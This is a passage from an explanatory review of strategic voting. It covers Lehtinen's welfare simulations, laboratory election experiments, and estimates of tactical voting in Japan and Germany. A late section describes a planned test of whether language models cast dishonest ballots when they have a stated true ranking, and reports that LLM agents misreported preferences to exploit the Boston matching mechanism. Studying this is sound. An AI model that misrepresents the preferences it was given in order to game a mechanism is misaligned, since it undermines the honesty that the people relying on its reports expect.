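2. It works out the truthful standings and shows each voter a slightly different, distorted version. The typical error in a candidate's share ranges from 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the assumptions.
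3. Each voter uses these figures to estimate which close races are likely.
4. Each voter casts the ballot with the highest expected utility, using the same rating formula as the voters in Myerson and Weber's model.
5. The computer compares the winner with the one that truthful ballots would have elected.

In step 3, the weight a voter gives to a close race between candidates j and k simplifies to

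p(j,k) = 2Φ(−d/2σ).

Here d is the gap between the expected leader and whichever of j and k is further behind, σ is the size of the error the voter expects in the figures, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The weight is 1 when there is no gap and shrinks towards 0 as the gap grows. Only the ratios between the weights affect the voter's choice.

Suppose a supporter of z sees a poll with x on 35 percent, y on 34 and z on 31, and thinks the typical error is 1.3 points. The race between x and y gets a weight of 0.70, and each race involving z gets 0.12. If she values z at 1 and x at 0, she votes for y instead of z under plurality when y is worth more than 0.39 to her. Under approval voting, she approves y as well as z when y is worth more than 0.15. A supporter of x who ranks y second and sees the same poll approves y only if y is worth more than 0.85,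 because y is her favourite's main rival. A truthful approval voter ignores the poll and approves a second choice worth more than the average of the three candidates, which here means more than 0.5.

### Counterbalancing

Lehtinen was most interested in electorates where one candidate, x, is widely acceptable. In his simulations, if a voter's favourite is worth 1 and their last choice 0, their second choice is normally worth 0.5 on average. In the most extreme version, a second choice is worth 0.75 on average to voters who rank x second and 0.25 to those who rank y second. Each candidate still has about a third of the first choices, but x is almost always the utilitarian winner.

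Lehtinen (2010) reports in *Behavioral Heterogeneity Under Approval and Plurality Voting* that truthful plurality ballots elect x in only a third of these elections, no more often than a lottery would. Strategic voting raises that share. Approval voting often elects x close to 100 percent of the time, and does well whether voters are strategic or truthful.

The table shows how strategic voters behaved in one of the approval simulations. The last column also includes the third of voters who rank each candidate first.

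| Candidate | Approved by this share of the voters who rank it second | Approved by this share of all voters |
|---|---|---|
| x | 87% | 62% |
| z | 50% | 50% |
| y | 12% | 37% |

Lehtinen calls the mechanism counterbalancing. Every candidate gains some strategic votes and loses others. Voters desert their favourite more readily when they like their second choice almost as much, so a candidate who is the second choice of many voters gains more votes than they lose. Strategic votes therefore carry information about the intensity of voters' preferences, and Lehtinen's defence of strategic voting relies on this.

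Lehtinen (2007), in *The Welfare Consequences of Strategic Voting in Two Commonly Used Parliamentary Agendas*, follows 29 simulated voters through a parliamentary procedure in which x faces y and the winner faces z. Since y would beat x by 16 to 13 and z by 17 to 12, truthful voting elects y. But voters who rank x second value it at 0.74 on average, while those who rank y second value it at only 0.35. In the first round, four voters who prefer y to x vote for x, and one who prefers x to y votes for y. As a result, x wins by 16 to 13 and then beats z by 15 to 14. Total utility is 15.43, compared with 14.88 for y. (The paper prints 13.88 for y, but the utilities in its table add up to 14.88.)

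Two of the four voters who switched to x liked it nearly as much as y and thought it more likely to beat z. The other two ranked z first and x last. They voted for x because they expected z to beat it, but their votes helped x win. The group's total rose partly because of their mistake.

The full simulations of this procedure used 201 voters and 10,000 elections per setup. Strategic voting raised average utility in almost every setup, but the averages were only between about 0.51 and 0.535, on a scale where a randomly chosen winner would average 0.5. Utilitarian efficiency can make such gains look larger, because it counts electing a candidate only slightly worse than the best as a complete failure.

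### One voter's decision under the Borda count

Lehtinen (2007), in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, simulated the Borda count with 201 voters, three candidates and 2,000 elections per setup. Each voter received a noisy estimate of the candidates' truthful Borda scores and worked out how likely each candidate was to outscore each of the others.

One voter in the paper values her first, second and third choices at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. She thinks her first choice has a 0.7 chance of outscoring her second and a 0.8 chance of outscoring her third, and that her second has a 0.7 chance of outscoring her third. She is considering ranking her second choice last.

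The possible gain is the difference in utility between her top two candidates, weighted by how close their race looks:

[1 − 2 × |0.7 − 0.5|] × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.24.

The possible loss is that her third choice wins. The first part of the sum covers the case where her favourite would otherwise have won, and the second part the case where her second choice would have:

0.7 × 0.2 × 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.1) + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.04.

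The net gain is about 0.20. (The paper gives 0.18, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) She buries her second choice if the net gain exceeds a threshold that represents her reluctance to vote strategically. The table shows how her decision depends on how much she likes that candidate.

| Value of her second choice | Net gain from burying | Threshold of 0 | Threshold of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
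| 0.2 | 0.38 | buries | buries |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | buries | votes truthfully |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | buries | votes truthfully |

With a threshold of 0, she buries her second choice in all three cases, so her ballot gives no information about how strongly she feels. If the threshold is 0.25, she does this only when she doesn't like that candidate much.

In Lehtinen's simulations with a threshold of 0, between 60 and 62 percent of voters voted strategically, and utilitarian efficiency improved only if voters valued x more than y as a second choice, by about 0.2 on average. With a threshold of 0.25, which he considers the most realistic, 10 to 12 percent voted strategically and efficiency improved whatever the preference intensities. When he simulated the two kinds of misreport separately, compromising improved efficiency in every case, while burying improved it only when intensities were strongly linked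 to rankings.

His formula is closer to a rule of thumb than to a calculation of expected utility. It weights the gain by how close a race looks and the loss by how likely the third candidate is to come first. In a strict expected-utility calculation, both weights would depend on the chance that this one ballot changes the winner.

### Why no dark horse wins

These results differ from the 99-voter example, in which burying elected a candidate whom everyone ranked last. That outcome required more than three quarters of voters to bury and to lift the same weak candidate. Lehtinen's simulations had far fewer strategic voters, and some of them were compromising. The strategic voters also lifted different candidates, because they had different favourites and saw different poll figures.

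The simulations also had only three candidates, each the favourite of about a third of voters, so none was a dark horse. With three candidates, one whom every voter ranks last can at best tie, even if everybody buries. Suppose 50 of 100 voters rank A first and B second, and the other 50 rank B first and A second. If they all move their second choice to last place, A, B and the third candidate each get 100 points. A weak candidate with a few supporters can win, as C did in Green-Armytage's example, but 73 of the 100 voters had to bury for that to happen.

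Lehtinen's result is therefore good evidence that a modest amount of strategic voting under Borda need not do harm when several candidates have real support. It doesn't show that Borda is safe when parties organise their supporters to bury rivals, or when the ballot includes candidates hardly anyone wants.

### When only some groups are strategic

Counterbalancing works only if voters on different sides misreport. In the 2010 paper, Lehtinen simulated 1,000 elections per setup with 2,000 voters, and let some voters be strategic while the rest stayed truthful. Choosing half of all voters at random to be strategic weakened the effects but otherwise changed little. The results changed dramatically when he instead chose the strategic voters by their rankings.

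Under plurality, strategic voting does harm if only the supporters of x, usually the best candidate in utilitarian terms, vote strategically. They can desert x, while nobody else deserts a favourite to help x. These voters mostly hurt themselves, and would vote truthfully again if they knew that nobody else was being strategic. In another plurality result, which Lehtinen calls a catastrophe, everyone was strategic except the voters who ranked x second, so x lost strategic votes and gained none.

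A more serious problem with approval voting is that a strategic group can gain at everyone else's expense. Suppose how much voters like their second choices doesn't depend on their rankings. Under truthful approval voting, half of each group approve their second choice, so x, y and z all have about 50 percent approval. If only z's supporters stop approving their second choices, x and y fall to about 42 percent and z wins. Lehtinen had expected approval voting to cope well when some groups are strategic and others are not, and admits that his intuitions were "completely erroneous".

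He sees no particular reason for strategic voters to be concentrated among supporters of certain candidates, and the problem would be less worrying if they weren't. But richer and older voters seem to have an advantage in strategic voting, so there would be such a concentration if they prefer different candidates from everyone else.

Some procedures create the same imbalance even when all voters are equally strategic. Suppose a parliament first votes on whether to accept x, and chooses between y and z only if it rejects x. Only voters who rank x second have a reason to misreport, and they can do so only by voting for x. In Lehtinen's simulations, their misreporting raised average utility when x was widely liked as a second choice, but lowered it when x was little liked and y was liked far more.

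### Poor information and a majority standard

Bad information can make strategic voting harmful. In a three-voter example from the same paper, x would beat both rivals and has the highest total utility, but all three voters wrongly believe x would probably lose to z in the final round. So one of x's supporters votes for y in the first round, and y wins. Total utility falls from 2 to 1.9, and the voter who switched is worse off.

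In the large simulations, unreliable information produced better results than perfect information. Strategic voters who know everyone's preferences always elect the Condorcet winner under the procedure in which x first faces y, so the strength of their feelings has no effect on the result. When voters are unsure, their decisions depend partly on how strongly they feel, and with many voters, random errors tend to cancel out.

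This is an improvement only by the utilitarian standard. The fall in Condorcet efficiency that Laiho notes for the Borda count typically occurs under plurality and approval voting too, because the votes that help a widely liked candidate sometimes stop the majority's choice from winning. Lehtinen replies that if voters act on how strongly they prefer candidates, the strength of those preferences should count in judging the result. But what influences people's votes does not necessarily measure what is best for the group.

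### Three assumptions

The first assumption is that voters respond to the standings that truthful voting would produce. They do not expect others to vote strategically, and they never see a second poll. Lehtinen bases voters' starting beliefs on people's true preferences, which avoids the arbitrary starting beliefs that worried Laslier. His results therefore describe voters' first response to imperfect information, and the resulting vote totals may not support the beliefs they acted on.

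The information voters receive also matters under plurality. In the original model, a voter whose favourite seemed to have no chance might switch to a candidate she liked only slightly more than her last choice. Lehtinen thought this unrealistic, and ruled out switching to a candidate worth less than 0.2 on the voter's scale from 0 to 1. He also let the noisy figures reflect each candidate's share of total utility as well as first choices. With the limit on switching and figures based entirely on utility, plurality did almost as well as approval voting. This is unsurprising, because voters in that version receive a noisy measure of the quantity that defines the best candidate, which helps them elect that candidate. When the figures showed only first choices, plurality did clearly worse, even with the limit on switching.

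The second assumption is that all rankings are equally likely. With 2,001 voters, each candidate's share of first choices is then rarely more than about two percentage points from a third. Lehtinen chose this assumption because it produces as many close elections as possible, and strategic voting matters most in those. It also makes truthful voting easy to improve on, because truthful voting under plurality rule then picks a winner almost at random. If widely acceptable candidates also tended to have more first choices, truthful voting would elect them more often and strategic voting would have less room to improve the result.

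The third assumption is that researchers can add up different people's utilities. To test this, Lehtinen changed how much the outcome mattered to different groups without changing how anyone voted. In the most extreme case, he halved the utility gap between the best and worst outcomes for one group and increased it by half for another, so the second group's preferences counted three times as much. Strategic voting still raised average utility when the extra weight went to the voters who ranked y second, which worked against x. The result is therefore fairly robust to unequal weights, although all of these tests used the same near-tied electorates.

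### Simulations that count opportunities or find harm

Green-Armytage and colleagues reject the assumption that all rankings are equally likely as the basis for comparing voting rules, because real plurality elections rarely produce nearly equal vote shares. They still used it alongside more realistic sources, including 126,637 three-candidate elections built from surveys in which Germans rated politicians between 1977 and 2008. When voters were truthful, most of the 54 rules they tested elected the utilitarian winner about equally often, but plurality was one of the few that did poorly. Strategic voting therefore has more room to improve results under plurality than under most other rules.

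They measured how often a group could gain by misreporting, but did not simulate how strategic voting affects welfare. They argued that, other things being equal, it is reasonable to expect more such opportunities to mean more harm to society. Lehtinen thinks this reasoning is mistaken, because a rule with many opportunities for strategic voting may produce better results when voters take them. His simulations show that more misreporting need not mean more harm, but they cover too few rules and electorates to show that the expectation is usually wrong.

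Other simulations have found that strategic voting lowers welfare. In *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, Li, Shah and Giusti (2026) trained a neural network to act as a voting rule that takes voters' numerical scores for the candidates and assigns each candidate a probability of winning. They trained a second network to change the scores of strategic voters, about 20 percent of the electorate, to those voters' advantage. The changed scores lowered welfare whether it was measured by the sum of voters' utilities, their product or the utility of the worst-off voter.

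Li and colleagues trained the voting rule alongside the strategic voters. This made it more resistant to misreporting when those voters knew either only their own utilities or everyone's. Voters who knew how a truthful vote would turn out could still exploit the rule to some extent.

These results probably differ from Lehtinen's because the truthful ballots contain different information. The neural network receives each truthful voter's exact utilities, so a misreport can only distort them. Truthful plurality ballots contain nothing about second choices, so strategic votes can add information. The Borda count fits this explanation, because Lehtinen found that strategic voting helped least when second choices were on average worth half as much as first choices, which is the ratio built into Borda's points. The same reasoning may help explain the slight loss in Wilson's simulations, since some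 of them took utilities directly from the points a rule awards.

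## Testing the predictions in laboratory elections

In a laboratory election, researchers know what the voters want because they pay each participant according to who wins. In a real election, they have to infer this from the ballots. A participant who earns ten points if A wins, eight if B wins and one if C wins has a known ranking and strength of preference. Researchers can therefore count the strategic votes, work out who would have won if everyone had voted truthfully, and measure what the group gained or lost from strategic voting. Payment also makes welfare easier to add up, since all points convert to money at the same rate, although the money may matter more to some participants than to others.

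### Uniting against a Condorcet loser

The earliest of these experiments tested the divided majority, where theory allows several equilibria. In *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections*, Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1993) held plurality elections in which the third candidate, a Condorcet loser, would win if everyone voted truthfully. Opinion polls before the election significantly reduced how often this candidate won. The winner was usually the majority candidate listed first on the poll and the ballot, so the order of names was enough for majority voters to coordinate.

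Voters could use past results in place of a poll. When a group held a series of identical elections, the majority candidate who led early tended to win the later ones, and the other dropped out of contention. In groups with polls, the two majority candidates often took turns winning, so each camp got its favourite some of the time.

The same researchers then compared plurality, approval voting and the Borda count, with and without polls, in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues, 1996). The Condorcet loser occasionally won under every rule, whether or not there was a poll. Plurality races usually came down to two candidates, while approval voting and Borda often produced close three-way races. This is broadly what Myerson and Weber's theory predicts. By the end of a series, most votes in a group were consistent with a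 single equilibrium. Different groups settled on different equilibria, however, so the theory was better at identifying the possible outcomes than at predicting which one a group would reach.

### When the majority also has to learn which candidate is better

Bouton and colleagues tested their own theory of a majority whose members want the same thing but have different information. Each group had 12 students, and a computer added seven or nine votes for a candidate called gray. The computer chose a blue or red jar at random, and each student saw one ball from it, which matched the jar's colour two times out of three. Every student earned 200 euro cents if the winning candidate matched the jar's colour, 110 if blue or red won but didn't match, and 20 if gray won. Each group held 100 elections under one voting rule.

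A truthful plurality vote here is a vote for the colour of one's own ball. With seven votes for gray, truthful voting earns almost as much on average as everyone voting for the same colour, and 91 percent of votes were truthful. With nine votes for gray, at least ten of the 12 students have to vote for the same colour to beat gray outright. If all 12 vote truthfully, gray wins about 71 percent of the time and the average payment is about 70 cents. If they all unite behind either colour, gray always loses and the average payment is 155 cents, because the chosen colour is right half the time.

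The students in this harder case learned to vote strategically. In the first election, 94 percent voted for the colour of their ball, but by the last only 54 percent did. Each of the six groups ended up supporting a single colour, usually the first one to win more than six votes. Although the votes now revealed less information, average earnings rose from 101 cents in the first 50 elections to 148 in the last 50, about twice the expected earnings from truthful voting.

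But the six groups needed between 21 and 83 elections before one colour regularly got enough votes to win. Gray still won a tenth of the elections in the second half of the experiment.

Approval voting let students support both colours at once, and they earned more than under plurality in every comparison:

| Votes for gray | Rule | Average earnings in elections 1–50 (cents) | Average earnings in elections 51–100 (cents) |
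|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Plurality | 136.7 | 138.5 |
| 7 | Approval | 167.0 | 184.0 |
| 9 | Plurality | 101.2 | 147.8 |
| 9 | Approval | 146.8 | 169.0 |

Bouton and colleagues found that students made fewer mistakes under approval voting than under plurality, even though approval voting offers more ways to fill in a ballot. In the second half of the experiment, students made mistakes on about 4 to 5 percent of approval ballots and 9 to 11 percent of plurality ballots. The researchers counted a vote as a mistake if it was not a best reply to the equilibrium, so under plurality with nine votes for gray this meant voting for a colour other than the one the group had settled on.

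Students approved both colours on 23 percent of ballots when gray had seven votes, and on 49 percent when it had nine. The theory also predicted a rise, but from 36 to 70 percent. Many students always approved both colours, and many others always approved only the colour of their ball, whereas the theory assumed that everyone would sometimes approve one colour and sometimes both.

This division of labour works well. Suppose gray has seven votes, three students approve both colours and nine approve only one. At least one colour gets five or more of the nine single approvals. The three double approvals bring its total to at least eight, so gray cannot win. Bouton and colleagues showed that such specialisation can be an equilibrium, with 25 percent of students approving both colours when gray has seven votes and 58 percent when it has nine. These figures are closer to what the students did (24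 and 52 percent in the second half), but the researchers calculated them after seeing the data, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

A further test made the blue jar easier to recognise, with eight blue balls and one red. If everyone votes truthfully under plurality, blue now gets too many votes, so in equilibrium about 8 percent of students with a blue ball should vote red. Almost exactly that share did in five of the six groups, while the sixth united behind blue. This match gives the prediction only limited support, because about 9 percent of students also voted against their ball in the original version with seven votes for gray, where they had no good reason to. Students with a red ball almost stopped voting against it, at under 2 percent, which is stronger evidence.

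### A compromise that nobody ranks first

Defeating the Condorcet loser is only part of a majority's problem, because it may unite behind the wrong alternative. Granic (2016), in *The Problem of the Divided Majority*, gave groups of seven voters four candidates and the following payments, in units of experimental currency:

| Voters | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 supporters of A | 100 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
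| 3 supporters of B | 40 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| 2 supporters of C | 60 | 40 | 100 | 80 |
| Total for the group | 440 | 460 | 500 | 560 |

B is the Condorcet loser because the other four voters rank it last. D is the Condorcet winner and gives the group the highest total, but it is nobody's first choice. Each group voted eight times in a row with the same preferences under plurality, approval voting or Borda. Some groups knew how many voters had each ranking, while others saw only the results of earlier elections.

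This design lets researchers separate two effects distinguished by the political scientist Maurice Duverger. The mechanical effect is what a rule does with a given set of preferences, and the psychological effect is how voters adapt to the rule. If everyone votes truthfully under plurality, B wins with three votes, A and C get two each, and D gets none. Under Borda, truthful ballots elect D with 14 points, ahead of C with 11, B with 9 and A with 8. Under approval voting, all seven voters approve D if everyone approves their top two candidates. Borda and approval voting can therefore elect D, the compromise candidate, through the mechanical effect alone, whereas under plurality D can win only if voters abandon their favourites.

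When voters knew each other's preferences, they mostly elected D under all three rules. Without this information, they still often elected D under approval voting and Borda, but almost never under plurality. Nobody ranks D first, so truthful plurality results don't show that everyone finds it acceptable. With enough experience, voters under every rule learned to defeat B most of the time.

Defeating the Condorcet loser can make the group better or worse off. If the majority unites behind C, the group's total rises from B's 460 to 500. If it unites behind A, the total falls to 440, although four of the seven voters prefer A to B. Both totals are well below the 560 that D would provide, and Granic found that plurality's failure to elect D reduced total welfare. He suggests that countries that keep plurality elections could ask approval or Borda questions in opinion polls, so that voters learn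 which compromises have broad support.

Borda's success is encouraging because any of the four candidates can win in equilibrium. But this electorate is a weak test of burying, because if everyone else votes truthfully, no candidate's supporters can make their favourite win outright by burying D. For example, the three supporters of B have nine points to distribute among A, C and D. The other four voters give each of these candidates eight points, so at least one must finish with 11 or more, ahead of B's nine.

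Knowing other voters' preferences may not be enough to make people bury a candidate, even when doing so would help them. Sebastian Kube and Clemens Puppe found little manipulation in laboratory Borda elections until voters could see the actual votes. A poll of how people intend to vote might therefore encourage burying, even though it could also help voters notice a dark horse.

### When the majority's preferences form a cycle

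Without a Condorcet loser, voters have no common opponent to unite against. Tyszler and Schram (2015), in *Information and strategic voting*, studied this case with 24 groups of 12 students, each of which held 40 plurality elections. Before every election, the computer randomly gave each student one of three rankings: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. These rankings typically produce a majority cycle. A student earned ten points if their first choice won and one if their last choice won. The second choice was worth three points in half the groups and eight in the others. Within each of these halves, half the groups knew how many students had each ranking.

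The table shows the share of votes that went to the voter's second choice, which is what Tyszler and Schram count as a strategic vote:

| Value of second choice | Voters know only their own ranking | Voters know how many have each ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 5% | 17% |
| 8 points | 19% | 25% |

People voted strategically more often when they had less to lose by settling for their second choice, as Lehtinen assumed in the simulations. Information clearly increased strategic voting when the second choice was worth three points, but the increase was smaller and not statistically significant when the second choice was worth eight. Almost nobody voted for their last choice.

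Tyszler and Schram compared these results with a quantal response equilibrium, in which voters make mistakes, but fewer when a mistake would lose them more. They set the overall rate of mistakes using a pilot experiment in Brazil. When the second choice was worth three points, the model predicted 6 percent strategic votes without information and 16 percent with it, very close to the observed rates. When the second choice was worth eight points, the model predicted 31 percent with or without information, which was too high.

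In the informed groups, supporters of the candidate with the most first choices almost never deserted their favourite, while supporters of the candidate with the fewest voted strategically more than half the time. Voters who ranked the leader second were also more likely to vote strategically than those who ranked the leader last. When the second choice was worth eight points, the rates were 63 percent and 38 percent, and the model had predicted that order. It had predicted the reverse for a second choice worth three points, but the rates were 44 percent and 29 percent. One possible explanation is that joining the leader is simpler than organising a coalition to stop them.

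This helps explain why more strategic voting came with a more predictable winner. The candidate with the most first choices won in 72 to 88 percent of elections in the uninformed groups, and in 93 to 96 percent in the informed ones. (In a tie for the most first choices, Tyszler and Schram counted the candidate the remaining voters preferred.) Informed voters could see who was ahead, and many of their strategic votes went to that candidate, whereas uninformed voters who deserted their favourite could not know whom they were helping. In a follow-up experiment, *Strategic Voting in Heterogeneous Electorates* (Tyszler and Schram, 2013), students in the same election had different values for their second choice, and strategic votes again appeared to help the leader when voters had information.

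Tyszler and Schram conclude that accurate polls are enough for plurality voting to combine people's preferences correctly. But they define the correct winner as the candidate with the most first choices. Truthful plurality voting always elects that candidate, apart from ties, so strategic voting could match the truthful result but never improve on it.

Measuring welfare by the payments can give a different answer. Suppose five students rank the candidates A, B, C, four rank them B, C, A and three rank them C, A, B, so that A has the most first choices. Each student earns ten points if their first choice wins and one point if their last choice wins. If second choices are worth three points, the group earns 63 points when A wins, 58 when B wins and 47 when C wins. If they are worth eight, the totals are 78, 83 and 67, so the group earns five points less by coordinating on A than on B. The leader's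 high success rate shows that information helped voters coordinate, but not that they coordinated on the best candidate for the group.

### From the laboratory to a real electorate

All these experiments used small electorates, in which one vote often has a realistic chance of changing the result. Tyszler and Schram argue that their theory's success with groups of 12 gives some confidence in its predictions for larger ones. But a citizen among millions has much less reason to work out the best vote and far fewer chances to learn from mistakes. The groups that faced nine votes for gray needed dozens of elections to unite, and they held them all within about an hour. At one election every four years, even 21 elections would take more than 80 years. Real voters would need parties and repeated polls to coordinate faster.

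Participants also knew exactly what each result was worth to them, or at least how its value depended on the colour of the jar. Any information they received about other people's preferences was accurate, whereas real polls contain errors and people may answer them strategically, as they seemed to do in the 1996 experiment. The laboratory also removes most of the reasons for loyalty. A student who switches from blue to red betrays no party or principle, so experiments may overstate how willing people are to vote strategically when they understand the situation.

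The small number of candidates matters most for Borda. The 99-voter example needed a fourth candidate whom everyone ranked last, and extra weak candidates made burying more dangerous. An experiment with three serious candidates, or with one strong compromise among four, can't rule out that kind of failure.

These experiments also don't test the model in which voters revise their votes one at a time, because in a series of elections everybody can change their vote at once, and each result may earn them money. In *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting*, Meir and colleagues called for studies of how people vote when they can revise, inside and outside the laboratory, and of whether revising improves welfare. They asked the same questions about artificial agents.

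### Language models as voters

Language models can also vote in elections, with a true ranking that researchers give them in their instructions. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether models find profitable misreports. It uses 600 elections with five voters and three to five candidates, under plurality, approval voting, Borda, instant runoff and Copeland's method. The model sees its own ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. The elections are small enough for a program to try every ballot the model could cast and record which ones would help. A profitable misreport exists in exactly half the elections.

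The paper publishes the test and some reference scores, but no results for language models, so it doesn't show how often models find a profitable misreport or how their misreports change total welfare. The reference scores show how well a voter would do by choosing a ballot at random. Where a profitable misreport exists, such a voter finds one 22 percent of the time, ranging from 13 percent under Borda to 30 percent under instant runoff. But random ballots often make the outcome worse for the voter, so the average gain is only 0.05 places in the voter's ranking, compared with 1.26 for the best possible ballot.

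Chance success is a poor guide to which voting rules are easy to exploit. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite work by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. Borda was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate, and instant runoff was comparatively difficult.

The test will use four versions of the instructions. One asks the model to vote according to its true preferences, one tells it to get the best winner it can, one reminds it that honest voting matters, and one tells it to act as an expert in voting theory. Comparing the votes cast under each version should show whether a model that votes truthfully does so because of its instructions or because it cannot find a better ballot.

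The planned welfare measure scores each winner by the points that truthful Borda ballots would give them. In Borda elections, a misreport can therefore only lower welfare or leave it unchanged, which is the same bias as in the measure Branzei and colleagues used. Under the other rules, a misreport can also raise welfare, so those results will be more informative. Only one voter in each election can misreport, so the test will not show what happens when many models misreport at once.

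There is already some evidence that language models misreport in a related task. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), models submitted ranked lists to procedures that match participants with places. One procedure, the Boston mechanism, fills each place with participants who ranked it first before considering anyone else. With full information about preferences and places, the models could work out how to exploit this mechanism. Compared with truthful reporting, more of them ended up with a better match than with a worse one. Under a more complicated procedure called EADA, few models gained by misreporting, and those that tried often got a worse match than if they had reported truthfully.

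## Measuring tactical voting in real elections

In a real election, researchers can see how many votes each candidate got, but not which candidates the voters preferred. They use the votes, and sometimes surveys, to estimate how many voters would vote for someone other than their favourite if that would get them a better result, how many actually do, and how many elections have a different winner as a result. People call all three of these "the amount of tactical voting", although the numbers can be very different.

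In the electorate of 100, 40 voters rank A, B, C, another 35 rank C, B, A, and 25 rank B, C, A. Suppose everyone is willing to vote tactically and expects a close race between A and B. A's and B's supporters do best by voting for their favourites, so although all the voters are strategic, only C's supporters, 35 percent of the electorate, desert their favourite. They vote for B, who wins instead of A. If only ten of C's supporters are willing to switch, ten percent of voters desert and A still wins, by 40 votes to 35.

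Researchers can estimate how many people voted tactically by asking them in a survey whom they liked best and whom they voted for. To estimate how many others would have voted tactically in a different race, they have to compare how similar voters behave when their incentives differ. To count the races in which tactical voting changed the winner, they also need to know where the tactical voters live and whom they switched to, because a few hundred votes can change the result in a close race but not in a safe seat.

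### What surveys miss

Surveys estimate that 3 to 17 percent of people vote for someone other than their favourite, according to the review of earlier studies in a 2017 draft of Pons and Tricaud's *Expressive Voting and Its Cost*. The paper describes two opposing errors in these surveys. Some people falsely claim to have voted for the winner, which makes tactical voting look more common. Others adjust their stated preference to match their vote, which hides it. Surveys also rarely include enough people in each constituency to show whether tactical votes changed the winner.

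Even when measured accurately, the share of voters who vote tactically is a poor guide to how willing people are to do so, because most voters favour a candidate who has a chance. If 20 percent of voters favour a candidate with no chance and a quarter of them vote for someone else, only 5 percent of all voters vote tactically.

### Many strategic voters, few deserters

Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, estimated both willingness and desertion in Japan's 2005 House of Representatives election. They define strategic voters as those who vote as if their own vote will decide the result, and call a vote for anyone except one's favourite "misaligned". In that election, 300 of the 480 seats went to the plurality winners in single-member districts. According to Pellissier's (2012) slides on the paper, Kawai and Watanabe narrowed these to 175 districts that had three or four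 candidates, at least two municipalities, and no recent municipal mergers.

Kawai and Watanabe compared the votes in each municipality with its residents' income, education and age, rather than using surveys. Suppose two municipalities are equally liberal, but one belongs to a liberal district and the other to a conservative one, and both districts have a liberal, a centrist and a conservative candidate. If everyone votes truthfully, the two municipalities should vote in much the same way. If liberals in the conservative district think their candidate has no chance, the strategic ones will vote for the centrist. Kawai and Watanabe used differences of this kind to estimate how many voters are strategic.

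The full model assigns each voter a utility for every candidate, based on ideology, the candidate's experience and hometown, and random factors. Truthful voters choose the candidate with the highest utility, while strategic voters use the rating formula from Myerson and Weber's model. The model assumes that everyone in a district has the same beliefs about which close races are likely. Because several combinations of preferences and beliefs can explain the same votes, the method produces ranges rather than single estimates.

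Between 63.4 and 84.9 percent of voters were strategic, but only 1.4 to 4.2 percent voted for someone other than their favourite. Most strategic voters therefore had no reason to switch. The published summary describes the second range as a share of strategic voters, but it may be a share of all voters, because an earlier draft uses the same wording for a figure that its results section gives as a share of all voters.

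In a 2010 draft, Kawai and Watanabe also simulated what would have happened if everyone had voted truthfully. The draft's estimates differ somewhat from the published ones. It estimates that 75.3 to 80.3 percent of voters were strategic and that 2.4 to 5.5 percent voted for someone other than their favourite.

| Party or group | Actual seats | Seats if everyone had voted truthfully |
|---|---|---|
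| Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) | 131 | 86–111 |
| Democratic Party of Japan | 35 | 52–75 |
| YUS, a moderately conservative group | 9 | 11–18 |
| Japanese Communist Party | 0 | 0 |

By this estimate, tactical voting gave the LDP between 20 and 45 extra seats out of 175. A few tactical votes can change many seats because many districts are close. If 3 percent of voters switch from a third candidate to the runner-up, they can overturn a lead of almost 3 percentage points. If they switch from the leader to the runner-up, they can overturn a lead of almost 6.

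However, the larger seat changes look doubtful. In the simulation, the LDP's average vote share falls by 4.0 to 7.1 points when everyone votes truthfully. A party cannot gain more tactical votes than people cast, and the draft estimates that at most 5.5 percent of voters cast one, so only the smaller losses fit that estimate. The comparison is rough because the draft averages vote shares over districts rather than over voters.

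Tactical voting hurt the Democrats, which is also surprising. Kawai and Watanabe estimate that the Communists were much closer to the Democrats than to the LDP, so one would expect Communist supporters to switch to the Democrats. They explain the result by noting that LDP candidates tended to be strong, while some Democrats and even more Communists were not.

Another possible explanation is that the model allows some unlikely beliefs. It requires only that a candidate with more votes be at least as likely as one with fewer votes to be in a close race with any given rival. Suppose a voter values the Democrat at 1, the LDP candidate at 0.75 and the Communist at 0. If she thinks the LDP candidate is equally likely to be in a close race with either opponent, the LDP candidate's rating is 0.5 × (0.75 − 1) + 0.5 × (0.75 − 0) = 0.25. The Democrat's is 0.5 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.125, so she abandons the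 Democrat for the LDP candidate. The model allows this belief even when the Communist is far behind, although few real voters would hold it then.

In slides on a 2011 version of *Inferring Strategic Voting*, Xie raises a related doubt about districts with four candidates, where voters may disagree about which races are close. He suggests repeating the analysis without those districts. According to his summary, the 2011 version still found a considerable change in seats.

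These seat figures don't show whether tactical voting made the results better, because they compare it with truthful plurality voting, which can elect a Condorcet loser. If supporters of weak candidates helped the LDP beat a Democrat, the result was better by the standard of pairwise majorities only if most voters preferred the LDP candidate to the Democrat.

### The same voters under two rules

German elections allow a more direct comparison because each voter casts two votes, one for a local candidate elected by plurality and one for a party list under proportional representation. A supporter of a small party can give it the list vote and still use the candidate vote to help someone who can win. Pons and Tricaud describe an earlier study in which Jörg Spenkuch compared these votes and found that about one third of voters behaved strategically.

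*Expressive vs. strategic voters* (Spenkuch, 2018) used Germany's electoral system to test two theories of how people vote. In the pivotal-voter model, people care only about changing the result, so they should desert a candidate who has no chance of winning. In the expressive model, they get satisfaction from supporting their favourite, whatever the result. Neither theory could explain the main features of the data, and voters did not divide neatly into strategic and truthful types.

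This makes the Japanese estimate of strategic voters harder to interpret, because Kawai and Watanabe assume that every voter is either strategic or sincere. If the same person votes strategically in one election and sincerely in another, depending on what is at stake, the electorate has no fixed share of strategic voters. Lehtinen's simulated Borda voters, who misreport only when the gain exceeds a threshold, may behave more like real voters.

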